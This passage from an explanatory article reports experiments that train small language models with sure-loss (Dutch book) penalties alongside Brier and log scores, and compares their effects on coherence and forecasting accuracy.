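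This push follows the opponent's stakes, and a small enough step in that direction also lowers the total Brier penalty in every atom, as the comparison of the two tests showed. But training can't adjust each stated probability separately. It changes numbers inside the model that affect all its answers, so training on sure losses can make one set of answers coherent while making others less accurate.

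Developers could avoid this by leaving the model unchanged and adjusting its answers afterwards. According to Andrews, *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, 2025) shows that opponents can exploit both incoherent probabilities and inconsistent preferences in language models, and that processing the models' output reduces both faults. Such adjustments can raise or lower accuracy. When Dragonevskiy replaced a small model's probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, its accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on claims paired with their negations but fell from 50% to 47% on claims presented in two formats.

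### Coherent but uninformative

Dragonevskiy also trained models on a sure-loss penalty. The first experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and two kinds of bet. One exploited conflicts between a claim and its negation, and the other exploited conflicts between a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question about the same claim. All the models trained on facts with known answers, using a logarithmic penalty on the answer, and half also received the sure-loss penalty.

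The penalty almost eliminated conflicts between claims and their negations, lowering the typical profit from 0.331 to 0.003. But average accuracy on new facts was 79%, compared with 86% without the penalty, and two of the four models did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. The penalty doesn't depend on outcomes, so a model can easily satisfy it without being accurate. Some failed models gave everything a probability of 0.5, and others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

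A second experiment added a Brier penalty on claims whose truth was known, including negated ones. Ten models trained with all three penalties reached 85% accuracy on new facts, compared with 83% for models trained on the facts alone, and eight of the ten met the experiment's standard for stability. Dragonevskiy credits the Brier penalty with preventing the collapse. The experiment also saved each model several times during training and kept the version that did best on a mixture of accuracy and coherence, so this selection may have helped too.

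A later experiment left out the sure-loss penalty but kept the Brier penalty, which makes it possible to compare their effects. The table gives the opponent's profit per unit staked, as a median for negations and a mean for formats:

| Training | Claim and negation | Two formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Known facts | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Known facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
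| Known facts, Brier penalty and sure-loss penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The Brier penalty reduced conflicts over negation, presumably because it scored both the claims and their negations, but it did not reduce conflicts between formats. The sure-loss penalty reduced both. Training on known facts alone made the model less coherent about comparisons. For triples of claims such as "X is higher than Y", "Y is higher than Z" and "X is higher than Z", the average profit rose from about 0.004 to 0.020. Training with a proper score on individual facts can therefore improve accuracy while making the model's answers less consistent with one another.

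These results come from short template sentences and models that are small by current standards. Dragonevskiy found similar effects in Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family. With a 7-billion-parameter model, one of four runs collapsed under the same settings, although a few exploratory runs with different settings did not. The program is given the relations between claims in the template sentences, but these wouldn't be available in ordinary text. Dragonevskiy therefore also trained a small network to choose the bets from the prices and the surface features of the sentences. The network learned to put about 75% of its stake on combinations that could guarantee a profit, without labels identifying them.

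In the workshop abstract *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou compare the two approaches directly. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, penalises a model for Dutch books built from four templates. They claim that it produces more coherent answers than fine-tuning on the Brier score, both on questions like those in training and on others. The abstract gives no figures for this comparison, and Matta and colleagues' paper testing the three ways of measuring confidence has a nearly identical abstract that omits the training experiment. The claim is also only about coherence, which a model trained to avoid Dutch books should be good at. The abstract doesn't claim that this model's answers are more accurate than those of the model trained on the Brier score.

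### Using both

A sure-loss penalty does not correct the dogmatic forecaster, and a proper score can miss conflicts between questions that it scores separately. A developer can therefore add the two penalties together, scoring answers to settled questions and checking all answers for sure losses. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to A and 0.4 to not-A, and the training data contain outcomes only for questions like A, 90% of which turn out true. The score alone does not penalize the 0.4. The sure-loss penalty alone would lower both numbers by 0.15, to 0.75 and 0.25. The sum of the two penalties is lowest at 0.9 and 0.1, where the answer to A has its best expected score and no Dutch book is possible. Training on both penalties can therefore correct the answer to not-A without any outcomes for questions like it.

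The two penalties don't conflict at this point, so the developer doesn't have to trade accuracy against coherence there. Reaching it is difficult, as Dragonevskiy's unstable runs show, and the right balance between the penalties may differ from model to model. Coherence also lets known outcomes constrain other forecasts only where the questions are logically connected. The results of this year's elections don't constrain a forecast for 2040 unless some question in the training set links them, so a model could still give coherent but badly wrong answers about the distant future.

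Training on sure losses also makes coherence a less useful sign of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues found that more coherent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, but the models they tested had not been trained on the coherence checks. A model trained on those checks can pass them without forecasting any better, so its developer would need to test it on questions with known outcomes to find out whether its accuracy had improved.
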